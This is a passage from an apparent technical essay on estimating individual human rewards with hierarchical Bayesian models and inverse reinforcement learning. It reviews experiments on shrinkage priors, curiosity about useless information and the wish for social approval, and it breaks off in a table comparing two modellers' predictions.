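The two methods are equally accurate for a worker whose preference is 0.9 away from the mean. If preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 93% of workers are closer than that, and shrinkage reduces the average error from 0.31 to 0.14. A worker with a true preference of 1 would be extremely rare in such a population. But if the modeller's assumptions about the population are wrong, there may be many such workers, and shrinkage quadruples the error for each of them.

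### Priors from an earlier dataset

Gershman (2016), in *Empirical priors for reinforcement learning models*, took the population distribution from a separate group of people. The models describe how someone learns from rewards that the experimenter already knows, so the unknowns are features of the learner and not the reward. In the simplest one, a person keeps an expected reward Q for each option and updates it after each outcome:

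new Q = old Q + η × (reward − old Q)

The log-odds of choosing option A over option B are β(Q_A − Q_B), where Q is the value the person expects from each option. The learning rate η sets how much one outcome changes that expectation. When the sensitivity β is low, choices are noisy.

These two parameters are hard to tell apart. Suppose both expectations start at 0 and the first choice earns a reward of 1. The log-odds of repeating that choice are then β × η. A slow, consistent learner (η = 0.2, β = 5) and a fast, noisy one (η = 0.5, β = 2) both have log-odds of 1, so each repeats the choice with probability 0.73. After a second reward the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.82, so more data would distinguish the two learners, but slowly. Psychologists call a model "sloppy" when a change in one parameter can largely make up for a change in another.

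Gershman fitted the model to each person in the first dataset by maximum likelihood and used the distribution of those estimates as a prior. He then found the most probable parameters for each new person given the prior and that person's choices. He reported more reliable estimates, a better description of individual differences and more accurate predictions.

Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, doubted that Gershman's priors brought the estimates closer to the truth. The priors treated the parameters as independent, so they could favour common values of η and of β but could not express that a high β tends to go with a low η. This relationship makes the two parameters hard to estimate separately. Gershman also derived the priors from estimates made with the same sloppy models. Spektor and Kellen suggested that the priors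 might have improved prediction simply by moving each person's estimates towards common values, which prevents a model from fitting the noise in a short record.

Checking this requires people whose true parameters are known, so Spektor and Kellen simulated them. They first derived priors for Gershman's four models from the real choices of 166 people in experiments Gershman had published in 2015. Nearly all of these people made 100 choices between two options that sometimes paid a reward. Spektor and Kellen then simulated 1,000 people from each prior and another 1,000 with parameters spread evenly over the allowed range, and estimated everyone's parameters with and without the prior. The table gives r² between true and estimated values (1 would be perfect) for the simplest model.

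| Simulated population | Parameter | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the prior | Learning rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Matches the prior | Sensitivity | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Evenly spread | Learning rate | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Evenly spread | Sensitivity | 0.29 | 0.28 |

A correct prior improved estimates a little here, and an incorrect one made them slightly worse. But in the most complex model, which had two learning rates and a tendency to repeat the last choice, the prior lowered r² for that tendency from 0.44 to 0.22 even when it matched the population. Across all four models, estimating with a prior was neither consistently better nor consistently worse than estimating without one.

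This is a demanding test because r² does not measure the main benefit of shrinkage. Moving everyone's estimate the same fraction of the way towards the mean can halve the squared error without changing r². The results therefore show that the priors did not reliably help to tell people apart, but the priors may still have brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

Changing the experiment worked better. With a flat prior and a full Bayesian analysis of the simplest model, r² for the learning rate was 0.83. Doubling the number of choices raised it to 0.91, offering four options instead of two raised it to 0.88, and also showing people what the other option would have paid raised it to 0.90. The same changes raised r² for sensitivity from 0.52 to between 0.61 and 0.64. Sensitivity was still hard to estimate, and even with 2,000 choices per person, its 95% interval covered a third of the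 allowed range on average.

### A prior from the wrong population

Spektor and Kellen's second test concerned something closer to a reward, namely how much people mind losing money. In the data they used, people accepted or rejected gambles with equal chances of winning x dollars and losing y. The model gives the log-odds of accepting as

½ θ (x^α − λ y^α)

where θ is sensitivity, α describes how quickly extra dollars lose their value, and λ is loss aversion. Someone with λ = 2 and α = 1 values a chance to win $20 or lose $12 at 20 − 24, which is negative, so they will usually refuse.

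One group of 191 people saw gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. Another group of 198 saw gains of up to $20 and losses of up to $40. Estimates of λ were mostly above 1 in the first group and below 1 in the second. Spektor and Kellen made a prior from each group, this time including the relationships between parameters. They then simulated 1,000 people from the first group's distribution and estimated each person's λ with three priors.

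| Prior | r² for λ | Average width of the 95% interval, as a share of the allowed range | Intervals containing the true λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same population | 0.74 | 16% | 66% |
| From the other group | 0.72 | 10% | 31% |
| Flat | 0.51 | 36% | 78% |

The prior from the wrong group gave the narrowest intervals for each person's λ, but fewer than a third of them contained the true value. It still ranked people by loss aversion almost as well as the right prior did, and much better than the flat prior.

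Two results complicate this. In the reverse test, which simulated people from the second group's distribution, the other group's prior had a higher r² than the matching prior (0.69 against 0.59), and more of its intervals contained the true value (76% against 68%). The 66% in the table is also puzzling, because when the simulated people come from the prior itself, exact 95% intervals must contain the true value 95% of the time on average, however sloppy the model is. Spektor and Kellen attribute the shortfall to parameter trade-offs, but at least part of it must have another cause, such as the algorithm that approximated the intervals.

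### Better prediction without better recovery

A hierarchical model doesn't need a separate dataset, because it estimates the population distribution and the individuals together. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Reinforcement Learning* (van Geen and Gerraty, 2020) compared this method with Gershman's and found that the hierarchical model predicted new choices better and used the data more efficiently.

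Such an improvement in prediction is useful in itself, but it is weak evidence that the parameters are right. An observer who mistook the slow, consistent learner for the fast, noisy one would still perfectly predict the choice after the first reward. A prior can improve predictions by ruling out extreme values that fit neither learner, even if it steers the estimate to the wrong learner.

In IRL studies, the method that best predicts people's actions may be one that doesn't infer a reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. Their method, SC-AIRL, assumes that people look a limited number of steps ahead and that this number changes with the situation, whereas standard adversarial IRL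 assumes that they consider the whole future. A third method, behaviour cloning, copies people's actions without inferring a reward. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's action in held-out episodes.

| Method | Pedestrian | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 69% | 79% |
| SC-AIRL | 65% | 72% |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 55% | 63% |

SC-AIRL was about ten percentage points more accurate than the standard method but learned a similar reward. For the pedestrian task, the correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between repeated runs of a single method. For the motorway task, the figures were about 0.86 and 0.83 to 0.88. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from a better account of how people plan. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods could share an error, and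 nobody knows these people's true rewards. Kim and colleagues point out that several combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour.

In other recent studies of human choice, researchers use hierarchical fitting because they expect it to improve recovery as well as prediction. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age* (2025) gives this reason, especially for cases where each person supplies few data. Researchers usually check recovery by simulating data from the fitted model and fitting the same model to those data. *Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts* (2026) did this for the weights that people place on features of a situation, which are more like components of a reward than learning rates are. Recovery was generally good across 100 simulated datasets per model.

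However, simulating from the fitted model guarantees that the population has the shape the model assumes. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* therefore added a second test, with group values that differed from the fitted ones, to check that the procedure did not simply return the fitted values. Over both tests, 30 of the 32 group values fell within their 95% intervals, and every correlation between true and estimated individual values exceeded 0.5. A hierarchical model can thus recover values that differ from an earlier fit when the data contain enough information. But in *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making*, the rate of random errors in one model traded off against another measure of choice noise, and the fit recovered that rate poorly.

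### One bell curve for two groups

Suppose half of a workforce prefers the untried option by 2 on average and the other half by 4, perhaps because only the second half gets a bonus. Within each half, the standard deviation is 0.5. A modeller who doesn't know about the two halves fits one bell curve, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.25. If each worker's own estimate has an error variance of 0.31, c is 0.8. Shrinkage then moves the average estimates for the two halves to 2.2 and 3.8.

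A modeller who knows which workers get the bonus can give each half its own prior. This leaves the averages at 2 and 4 but makes the workers in each half look more alike than they are.

| | Difference between the halves | Standard deviation within each half | Difference divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Estimates with one prior | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
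| Estimates with two priors | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |

The last column gives the effect size, a ratio that researchers often report. It is too small with one prior and too large with two.

Valton, Wise and Robinson (2020), in *Recommendations for Bayesian hierarchical model specifications for case-control studies in mental health*, found the same two errors in a simulation. Their simulated patients and healthy controls learned which of several options was most likely to give a reward as the chances kept changing. They created 36 pairs of populations, ranging from complete overlap to clear separation, and resampled each pair 1,000 times. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect size.

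| People per group | Choices per person | One prior | Separate priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | −29% | +8% |
| 15 | 200 | −18% | +9% |
| 50 | 40 | −64% | +28% |
| 15 | 40 | −64% | +29% |

Both errors grew when each person made fewer choices, as the formula for c implies. Having more people per group did not reduce the error from a single prior, and the error was larger in bigger groups when each person made 200 choices. With the most data, using a single prior missed 6.0% of real differences and produced 0.5% false positives, while using separate priors missed 1.8% and produced 2.7%. Valton and colleagues recommend separate priors, which were closer to the truth in every row. However, separate priors tend to exaggerate differences between groups, which matters when a study tests whether two groups differ. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* (2026),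 for example, uses separate priors for people with high and low anxiety, although it also compares this with other prior structures.

Model comparison can't always identify the right structure. Valton and colleagues tried WAIC, a score that estimates how well a model would predict new data, and it did not reliably favour either version. The difference was clearer for the real data in *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay*, where a model with a separate distribution for each of two age groups beat a single distribution by 186 points. Fitting each person alone did far worse than both, finishing 1,620 points behind the two-group model. Using a slightly wrong population distribution therefore harmed the model much less than using none, at least for prediction.

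Separate priors also require the researcher to know who belongs to which group. Age and diagnosis are on record, but a study of drives and goals would need to group people by their goals, which the analysis is supposed to find. Valton and colleagues also mention keeping a separate prior for each group while using a higher-level distribution to pull the priors toward each other. With only two groups, the data provide little information about that distribution, so the modeller has to make strong assumptions about it.

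### From learning rates to drives

Most of these studies estimate learning rates and choice noise, so applying their results to rewards is an inference, though a reasonable one for a person's total preference for the untried option. Each choice gives information about that preference, and more choices reduce the estimate's error variance, so a suitable population prior should make estimates from short records more accurate here too.

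The inference fails when we try to divide that preference into drive and goal, because the recorded choices contain no information about how to divide it. In a sloppy model, by contrast, the data contain some information about each parameter.

Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, show how shrinkage behaves as information runs out. They write the weight on a person's own estimate (or on a single study's, in their applications) as

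c = 1 / (1 + λσ² / (Iτ²))

Here τ² is the population variance, σ²/I is the error variance, and λ is a pooling strength that equals 1 in an ordinary hierarchical model. (This λ is unrelated to loss aversion.) The important quantity is I, the amount of information in the data. If I grows with the number of observations, c approaches 1 and pooling stops mattering. But this information can also stay bounded as observations accumulate. If the error variance never fell below 0.31, the worker's estimate would always remain more than halfway towards the population mean.

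As I approaches 0, so does c, and the estimate approaches the population mean. That mean is a weighted average of the modeller's prior mean and everyone's own estimates, with each person's weight proportional to their c. If nobody's data contain any information, the population mean equals the modeller's prior mean, and so does every individual estimate. Fairall and Glinnan regard a prior's lasting influence as a strength where the data are weak, because it lets researchers bring in outside information. All the information about the split between drives and goals would have to come from outside the data.

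Shrinkage can also make a preference look more widely shared than it is. In the original workforce, true preferences had a standard deviation of 0.5, but the estimates after shrinkage would have a standard deviation of only 0.33. An analyst who treated any preference that varies little between people as a shared drive would be relying partly on similarity created by shrinkage. The population variance that the hierarchical model estimates directly is a better measure, but it can also be too small. A commentary on *Altered learning under uncertainty in unmedicated mood and anxiety disorders* found unusually strong shrinkage in estimates of how quickly anxious people learned from punishment. According to the commentary, the model had probably underestimated how much these people differed, possibly because of trade-offs with other parameters.

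## Are curiosity and the wish for approval separable and shared?

Experiments can test for a drive more directly than records of choices, which do not show which preferences come from a drive. If the experimenter keeps the payoff of someone's goal fixed and changes something that affects only the drive, any change in behaviour must come from the drive. Running the same experiment on many people also shows how much they differ. Psychologists and economists have tried this for both curiosity and the wish for approval, though some of their designs isolate a different part of the reward.

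### Information that is useful later

In everyday records, people know least about the options that seemed poor, because they mostly choose what pays well. Someone who avoids an unfamiliar supplier may dislike uncertainty, or may just expect worse prices. The Horizon task, from *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014), breaks the link between knowledge and payoff by controlling what people learn about each option before they choose.

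Participants play short games with two slot machines. Each machine gives points that vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 8, and the averages change from game to game. Participants can't choose the machine for the first four plays. In some games they play one machine once and the other three times, and in the rest they play each machine twice. They then get either one free choice or six.

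In a game with one free choice, participants can't use what they learn from it to earn more, but in a game with six, trying the less familiar machine early may help them choose better later. Researchers therefore measure how behavior changes from one-choice to six-choice games. "Directed exploration" is the increase in how often people choose the machine they have seen only once. "Random exploration" is the increase in how often they choose the machine with the lower average, in games where they have seen both machines twice.

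Wilson and colleagues concluded that when people have more time to benefit from information, they seek it out (directed exploration) and their choices become more variable (random exploration). Later work suggests that these are separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* found that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, in which each participant played 128 test games, found less random exploration in older adults.

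The comparison between games is poorly suited to measuring curiosity, however, because it cancels out whatever affects both kinds of game equally. Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing the less familiar machine are −0.5 with one choice left and 1 with six. The difference of 1.5 measures the information's value for earning points later, which is part of the person's goal. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that the comparison controls for people's tendency to approach or avoid ambiguity. The comparison also removes any curiosity that does not depend on the number of choices left.

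Any effect of curiosity is therefore included in the −0.5. The person could have no curiosity and a mild dislike of uncertainty worth −0.5, or curiosity worth 1 and a stronger dislike worth −1.5. The task can remove the usefulness of information from a total preference, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Differences between people in directed exploration need not be differences in curiosity either. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports the pattern we would expect if directed exploration partly measures patience, since information in this task is useful only later.

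### Information that is never useful

A cleaner test of curiosity gives people information they cannot use. Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, did this with lotteries. On each of 90 turns, a participant saw two lotteries, and the computer drew a prize from each. The participant could reveal only one of the prizes, but their winnings for that turn were the sum of both, whatever they did. At the end, the researchers paid out one randomly chosen turn, at 500 points to the dollar.

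The lotteries differed in their average prize and in how much the prizes varied. For most participants, one lottery had a variance of 3,200 and the other 800. Revealing the prize from the higher-variance lottery reduces the variance of the total winnings to 800, while revealing the other prize reduces it only to 3,200. Someone who only wants to know their total winnings should therefore always reveal the prize from the higher-variance lottery, even if its average prize is much lower.

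People did favour the wide lottery. Across 257 participants, the median weight on uncertainty was 1.53, which corresponds to choosing the wide lottery about 82% of the time when the average prizes are equal. But they also favoured the lottery with the higher average prize, which a wish to know the total cannot explain. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to savouring, the pleasure of being certain of a large prize even when the total is still unknown.

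Among the 140 participants who also did a version with losses, both effects were smaller but still present. They tended to reveal the lottery with the smaller expected loss, as if to avoid dwelling on the larger one.

This design controls for payoff only if participants believe that their choice doesn't affect their pay. Someone who thought they would receive only the prize they revealed would also pick the higher average. Kobayashi and colleagues tested laboratory participants' understanding with quizzes or questions afterwards. They also fitted a model in which people sometimes chose as if their choice affected their pay, and it did better for only 14 of the 257. People's preferences about what to reveal were mostly unrelated to their preferences between risky and safe payments. So the experiment convincingly separates a wish for information from a wish for money.

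It does not show how strong that wish is, because participants had to reveal one prize or the other. Adding the same amount to the value of both revelations would leave every choice unchanged, so a person who would rather know neither could make the same choices as someone eager to know both. Measuring the strength of the wish requires putting a price on revealing a prize.

In a second task, 90 participants chose which of two lotteries would pay them, and only one of the two showed its result at once. They gave up some expected winnings to find out, but not much. (The paper gives a median of 26.8 points for this task and 1.26 for the main one. Since it calls the first amount small and the second much larger, the two figures seem to have changed places. If so, the typical price was about a quarter of a cent in a turn that counted for payment.)

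Other researchers have also found that people will give up money or time for information they cannot use. In *Real or bogus*, 55% of participants would pay something to learn which lottery had determined their earnings, although they could not use the answer. In EJP Blog's *A conversation with Hayley Jach*, Jach describes studies in which many people looked up useless information even though it took extra time.

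A price of this kind can act as an anchor because it puts curiosity in the same units as a bonus. But the anchor may be far from universal, since almost half of the participants in *Real or bogus* would pay nothing. Any curiosity they had about the answer was worth less to them than the smallest price on offer.

*An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, which studied people early in the COVID-19 pandemic, raises a serious objection to calling such information useless. It argues that people generally pursue useful information, even when researchers had attributed their behavior to curiosity. In the study, people's motivational states steered them towards related information, but were also associated with more interest in information of every kind. The first finding means that some apparent curiosity belongs to G_i. The second would be a bigger problem for the equation R_i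 = D + G_i, because a strong goal would raise what looks like a general drive.

The objection is weaker for the lottery experiment, where it is hard to see how someone could use advance knowledge of a randomly drawn prize that they will receive anyway. It is stronger for trivia questions or news, because a fact that cannot affect pay in the laboratory may still be useful outside it.

The total in Kobayashi's design also includes two non-monetary motives. *Curiosity or savouring?* similarly reports that information-seeking depends on both uncertainty and whether the news is likely to be good. The experimenters could distinguish these motives because they varied the average prize and the spread independently. In the workplace, news about a new supplier may be both more uncertain and more likely to be good, and choices would then show only the combined effect of the two motives.

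*Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* later extended this work to choices where information affects earnings, and found the same habits. People still collected information inefficiently, although this greatly reduced their rewards. This could reflect a drive strong enough to compete with a goal. But how efficiently people sampled was related to traits including need for cognition, roughly the enjoyment of effortful thinking, so some of them may have been making mistakes. An observer who models those mistakes as preferences would overestimate the drive.

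### Choosing in public and in private

The obvious way to test for the wish for approval is to vary whether anyone is watching. In the Click for Charity experiment, 161 Princeton undergraduates could spend up to five minutes pressing two keys in turn. Each pair of presses earned money for a charity, starting at 1 cent and falling in steps to 0.01 cents. Half of the conditions were private and half were public. In the public conditions, participants had to tell the others at the end which charity they had worked for and how much they had raised.

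The researchers also varied whether participants could earn the same amount for themselves, and whether the charity was the American Red Cross or the National Rifle Association (NRA). They randomly assigned participants to all these conditions. The table gives the average number of pairs for charities that participants believed other students approved of.

| Pay for the participant | Private | Public | Effect of being seen |
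|---|---|---|---|
| None | 548 | 822 | +274 |
| Same amount as the charity | 740 | 702 | −38 |

When participants were not paid, being seen raised their effort by half, a statistically significant increase. The charity received the same amount per press whether or not participants were seen, so concern for the charity cannot explain the increase. Participants were also not just showing off how fast they could press, because being seen did not significantly increase effort for charities they thought other students disliked.

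The extra 274 pairs measure the effect of having an audience, which is not necessarily a wish for approval for its own sake. Some participants may have wanted what approval could bring them, since a good reputation is useful among people one will meet again. The 548 pairs in private also include any effort people made to think well of themselves. The researchers treat self-image as the same in public and private, so it cancels out of the comparison.

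When people were paid, being seen no longer had an effect. The researchers suggest that onlookers can no longer tell whether someone is pressing to help or to earn money. If that is right, the strength of the drive for approval depends on the payoff of the goal. The earlier workplace calculation raised a bonus and held everything else constant. For visible good deeds, raising the bonus would also reduce the approval they bring, and the calculation would attribute that drop to the bonus.

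The key-press data do not quite prove this, because they measure effort, not reward. Pay per pair fell as people pressed more. The next pair was worth a quarter of a cent at 548 pairs and less at 822, so pay should have had a smaller effect in public even if the rewards simply added up. Tiredness does not explain the smaller effect, because 26 other students averaged 1,290 pairs in a separate test when they could earn up to $20 in bonuses.

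The disliked charities give a fairer comparison, because effort without pay was low both in private and in public. Pay raised effort from 204 to 559 pairs in private but had no significant effect in public. This favours the signalling explanation, but the difference between the two effects has a p-value of about 0.06, or about 0.3 if the analysis uses only the NRA. Each of the eight conditions had about 20 people.

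The researchers repeated the design with 151 people on exercise bikes at a gym, with a dollar per mile going to charity. Pay added 0.56 miles to private rides and nothing to public ones (p = 0.057 for the difference). But being seen, without pay, added only 0.28 miles, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that people who care most about their image stayed away because they could not choose their charity. The gym results therefore support the claim that pay works less well in public, but only weakly replicate the effect of an audience.

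Different audiences also approve of different actions. At Princeton, 92% of students identified positively with the Red Cross and 72% negatively with the NRA, and the researchers note that students at a university in a pro-gun state might differ. Everyone could want approval equally and still get it for different actions. A shared function D(s,a) would then be wrong even if the drive were universal. The modeller would have to include the expected approval from each person's community in the state, and give everyone the same reward for it.

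### Differences in curiosity between people

Participants in Kobayashi's experiment differed widely, which the averages don't show. The table groups them by whether each effect was statistically detectable in their own choices. In the version with losses, the "better" lottery is the one with the smaller expected loss.

| What the participant preferred to reveal | Gains (257 people) | Losses (140 people) |
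|---|---|---|
| The more uncertain prize | 17% | 21% |
| The more uncertain and the better prize | 49% | 17% |
| The better prize | 18% | 20% |
| The better and the less uncertain prize | 5% | 14% |
| The more uncertain and the worse prize | 5% | 17% |
| No detectable preference | 5% | 11% |

Two people in the version with gains fit none of these rows. In that version, 71% of participants had a detectable preference for the more uncertain prize and 72% for the better one, but only 49% had both. Some of the others may have had preferences too weak to show up in 90 choices. But some people reliably preferred the opposite, which weak data cannot explain.

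These preferences were fairly consistent between gains and losses, with a correlation of 0.65 for the weight on uncertainty and 0.49 for the weight on the better prize. Money was fixed in both versions, so financial goals cannot explain this consistency.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, looked for lasting differences outside lotteries. In five studies, they asked 543 participants how much they would like to know each of 40 things. In some studies, participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on traits such as intelligence. Others covered finance, such as exchange rates, or health, such as whether the participant carried a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Participants also rated how useful each answer would be, how much better or worse knowing it would make them feel, and how often they thought about the subject.

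All three ratings helped predict what people wanted to know. Kelly and Sharot then estimated the three weights for each person and called a motive dominant if its weight was at least 1.25 times each of the others. The table gives the share of people with each dominant motive in the first study of each topic.

| Dominant motive | Own traits (80 people) | Finance (122) | Health (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
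| Usefulness | 20% | 43% | 58% |
| Feelings | 28% | 18% | 20% |
| Frequency of thought | 26% | 20% | 11% |
| None | 26% | 20% | 11% |

These percentages probably exaggerate how specialised people are. Someone whose true weights are all 0.10 would count as having a dominant motive if estimation error raised one of them to 0.13. With only 40 items per person, such errors must be common.

Repeating the test gives a better idea of how much of the difference between people is real. Kelly and Sharot measured stability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in measured weights that comes from lasting differences between people. For questions about people's own traits, asked three weeks apart with different traits, the correlation was 0.30 for usefulness, 0.54 for feelings and 0.56 for frequency of thought. For questions about finance, the corresponding figures were 0.32,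 0.33 and 0.02. The differences are not just noise, because people's weights changed less between sessions than in any of 10,000 comparisons that paired one person's first session with someone else's second.

Kelly and Sharot also compared finance with health in 38 people who had answered both sets of questions, on average more than five months apart. The correlations were 0.62 for usefulness and 0.45 for feelings, while the correlation for frequency of thought could have arisen by chance. Oddly, usefulness appeared more stable across two topics and five months than within finance over three weeks, but with only 38 people the estimate is imprecise.

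Only part of this concerns a drive, because usefulness depends on a person's goals, and it mattered more for questions about finance and health than for questions about participants' own traits. The questions about traits also mix curiosity with approval, because participants would learn what their friends and family think of them. A person who expects praise may want the praise more than the knowledge. Participants also only stated what they would like to know, without having to give anything up for it.

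*Multifaceted information-seeking motives in children* (Molinaro, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 521 children aged 4 to 12, which found that school-age children already combine several motives for seeking information. This makes it less likely that the mixture in adults comes only from their jobs and education, though it does not show that the motives are innate.

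### Whether curiosity is one thing

If people have a general curiosity that varies only in strength, those who are curious in one task should be curious in others. In the largest test of this, *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure* (2024), Jach, Cools and colleagues gave 820 people nine tasks and 15 personality measures. The variation shared across tasks lay along one dimension, from directed to random exploration.

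This is some support for a common factor, but it is not clear that the factor is a taste for information. People at one end respond to how much they could learn and people at the other choose more haphazardly, a difference that skill, effort or attention could also produce. The personality results support the same doubt. The best predictors of people's positions included need for cognition, thrill seeking, stress tolerance and extraversion, but not the traits that psychologists usually regard as the core of curiosity, such as openness to experience and joyous exploration. Jach and colleagues conclude that "curiosity" is an umbrella term for several processes, only some of which are measured by both tasks and questionnaires.

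Other comparisons of tasks with questionnaires also find little agreement. The review *Exploring the Convergence of Curiosity across Behavioural Tasks and Personality Trait Questionnaires* finds only mild overlap, which depends on the task and the kind of curiosity. In *Curiosity for information predicts wellbeing mediated by loneliness during COVID-19 pandemic*, people who scored higher on curiosity were more interested in information about themselves, but the correlation was only 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. For information about others, it was 0.13 and not significant. In the EJP Blog interview, Jach says her earlier studies found that openness did not predict who looked up useless information.

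The 2025 paper *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* supports Jach and colleagues' finding that something about exploration carries over between tasks, but not their finding that personality predicts it. So there is decent evidence that people explore in characteristic ways, but the evidence conflicts on how those ways relate to being a curious person.

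Most psychologists no longer treat curiosity as a single quantity. *Dimensions, Measures, and Contexts in Psychological Investigations of Curiosity*, a survey of the field, counted 34 articles that did, or 14% of those it included. *The Curious U* adds that some motives for seeking useless information have nothing to do with gaining knowledge and can compete with it. *Boredom and curiosity* distinguishes boredom, which pushes people away from monotony towards anything more informative, from curiosity, which draws them towards a particular gap in what they know. Either could lead a worker to try a new supplier, but making the worker's job more varied would remove only the boredom.

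Some researchers also describe types of curious people. *Interpersonal curiosity as a tool to foster safe relational spaces* reports that Kashdan and colleagues used a questionnaire covering five dimensions of curiosity to identify four subgroups of people. *Hunters, busybodies and the knowledge network building associated with deprivation curiosity* (2021) contrasts busybodies, who collect a little information about many things, with hunters, who pursue a few subjects in depth. But it treats these as styles that the same person can show to different degrees.

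The choice data do not establish types either. Kobayashi and colleagues grouped their participants to make the results easier to see, and they warn against treating the groups as distinct categories. Kelly and Sharot's threshold of 1.25 would split participants into groups even if their weights varied smoothly. Evidence for types would be several clusters of many people, with few people in between, and the same clusters reappearing when those people are retested.

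All this evidence comes from narrow samples. Kobayashi and colleagues recruited participants at Columbia University and on Amazon's platform for online work, and Kelly and Sharot recruited theirs on two such platforms. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, published in 2026, describes a theory by the psychologists Hatano and Inagaki that humans and higher animals are inherently curious. In this theory, one kind of curiosity regulates how much stimulation they get, and another resolves conflicts in what they know. Notably, researchers in Japan arrived at a common system with more than one kind of curiosity, but showing that people everywhere share it would still require giving the same task to people in different cultures.

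### Differences in sensitivity to likes

Social media provide long records of approval because each post shows how many likes it received. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) used over one million posts to test whether people learn from likes as they would from other rewards. They note that people often compare social media to a Skinner box, a cage in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, but that there was little direct evidence for the comparison.

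As in the learning models that Gershman fitted, someone who gets more likes than they expected should become keener to post. The observer can then estimate how strongly each person's posting responds to likes. This estimate is a closer measure of a drive's strength than a count of posts, since a person may post often for reasons unrelated to likes.

Evidence that people post more after receiving more likes still does not separate a wish for approval from a wish for what approval brings. A shop owner whose sales rise with likes will also post more after a week with many likes. Data from users cannot show that everyone has the drive either, because people who don't care about likes may never join the platform or may soon leave.

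da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted a model of the same kind to 16,613 Instagram users with more than 1.6 million posts. Adolescents were more sensitive to likes than adults. If strength changes with age, then a drive estimated from adults is too weak for teenagers, and one estimated from a mixture of ages is wrong for both.

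However, teenagers may respond more to likes because of their goals, since online popularity may matter more at school than at work. In a second study, an experiment with 194 people, a reduction in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. People don't choose their mood to serve a later purpose, so this is better evidence that likes themselves matter more to adolescents, although losing a useful reputation could also upset them.

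In their third study, da Silva Pinho and colleagues scanned the brains of 96 young adults and found that sensitivity to feedback correlated with the volumes of structures deep in the brain. The 2025 review *The Effects of Social Feedback Through the "Like" Feature on Brain Activity* reports that a region involved in reward responds more strongly to positive feedback in people who use social media more intensely. These correlations fit a drive that everyone has in different strengths. They do not show whether the brain differences came first, since years of heavy use could also change how people respond.

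### Shared kinds of drive with different strengths

The evidence best supports a few common kinds of motive that vary in strength between people. A single drive of equal strength is hard to reconcile with the lottery experiment, where some people reliably made opposite choices even though everyone faced the same payoffs. Distinct types remain possible, but these data can be explained without them. The evidence is weaker for approval because it mostly shows how audiences and likes affect groups, not how each individual behaves across situations.

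A model that matches this evidence has several drives, with personal weights:

R_i(s,a) = Σ_k w_ik D_k(s,a) + G_i(s,a)

D_k is a kind of drive, such as reducing uncertainty, savouring good news or winning approval, and w_ik is its strength in person i. If each drive had the same strength in everyone, the sum would reduce to a single D and the original equation would be correct. If people fell into types, the weights would take only a few combinations of values, and the mixture models described earlier would be suitable, with a separate D for each type.

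If the weights on the drives vary smoothly across people, a modeller can still write R_i = D + G_i by defining D as the average of the weighted drives. But G_i then includes how a person's drives differ from the average, as well as their goals. If curiosity is worth 2 on average and 3 to Ann, and she has a bonus worth 1, her G_i is 2. Half of that is the bonus and half is her extra curiosity, which she will keep when she changes jobs.

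The average may also not describe any individual, as in the grid with gold and silver. If Ann cared only about reducing uncertainty and Ben only about good news, Ann would readily choose a wide lottery and Ben one with a high average prize, but the average person would be torn between the two.

The experiments supply the outside information needed to determine curiosity's average level, which pooled records of work could not. If a lottery pays its prize whether or not participants look at the result, looking engages their curiosity, and their goals have very little influence on the choice. Charging them to see the result measures the level of curiosity in money.

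To use that level for the workplace, the modeller has to assume that curiosity about a lottery prize has a known relation to curiosity about a supplier. This assumption is weak because the tasks overlap only mildly with questionnaires, and the meaning of the one dimension that Jach's tasks shared is uncertain. It would be better to measure how much the workers whose choices are being modelled would pay for useless information about suppliers.

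## When a wrong split changes predictions

In the running example, a workforce prefers the untried option by 3 in log-odds. One modeller attributes this preference entirely to a shared drive (D = 3, with an average goal of 0), and another attributes it entirely to goals (D = 0, with an average goal of 3). Both predict that people at work will choose the untried option with probability 0.95, so the disagreement does not affect forecasts of choices at work.

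On a free day, with no quota or bonus, the same people choose between a café they know and one they have never tried. If the drive works the same way outside the office, the first modeller predicts that they will try the new café with probability 0.95, and the second predicts 0.5.

### Adding a goal and replacing one

The free day is one of several changes that could happen to these workers. The table gives each modeller's predicted preference for the untried option, with the probability in brackets.

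| Change | D = 3, average goal 0 | D = 0, average goal 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (0.95) | 3 (0.95) |
| A further bonus worth 1 | 4 (0.98) | 4 (0.98) |
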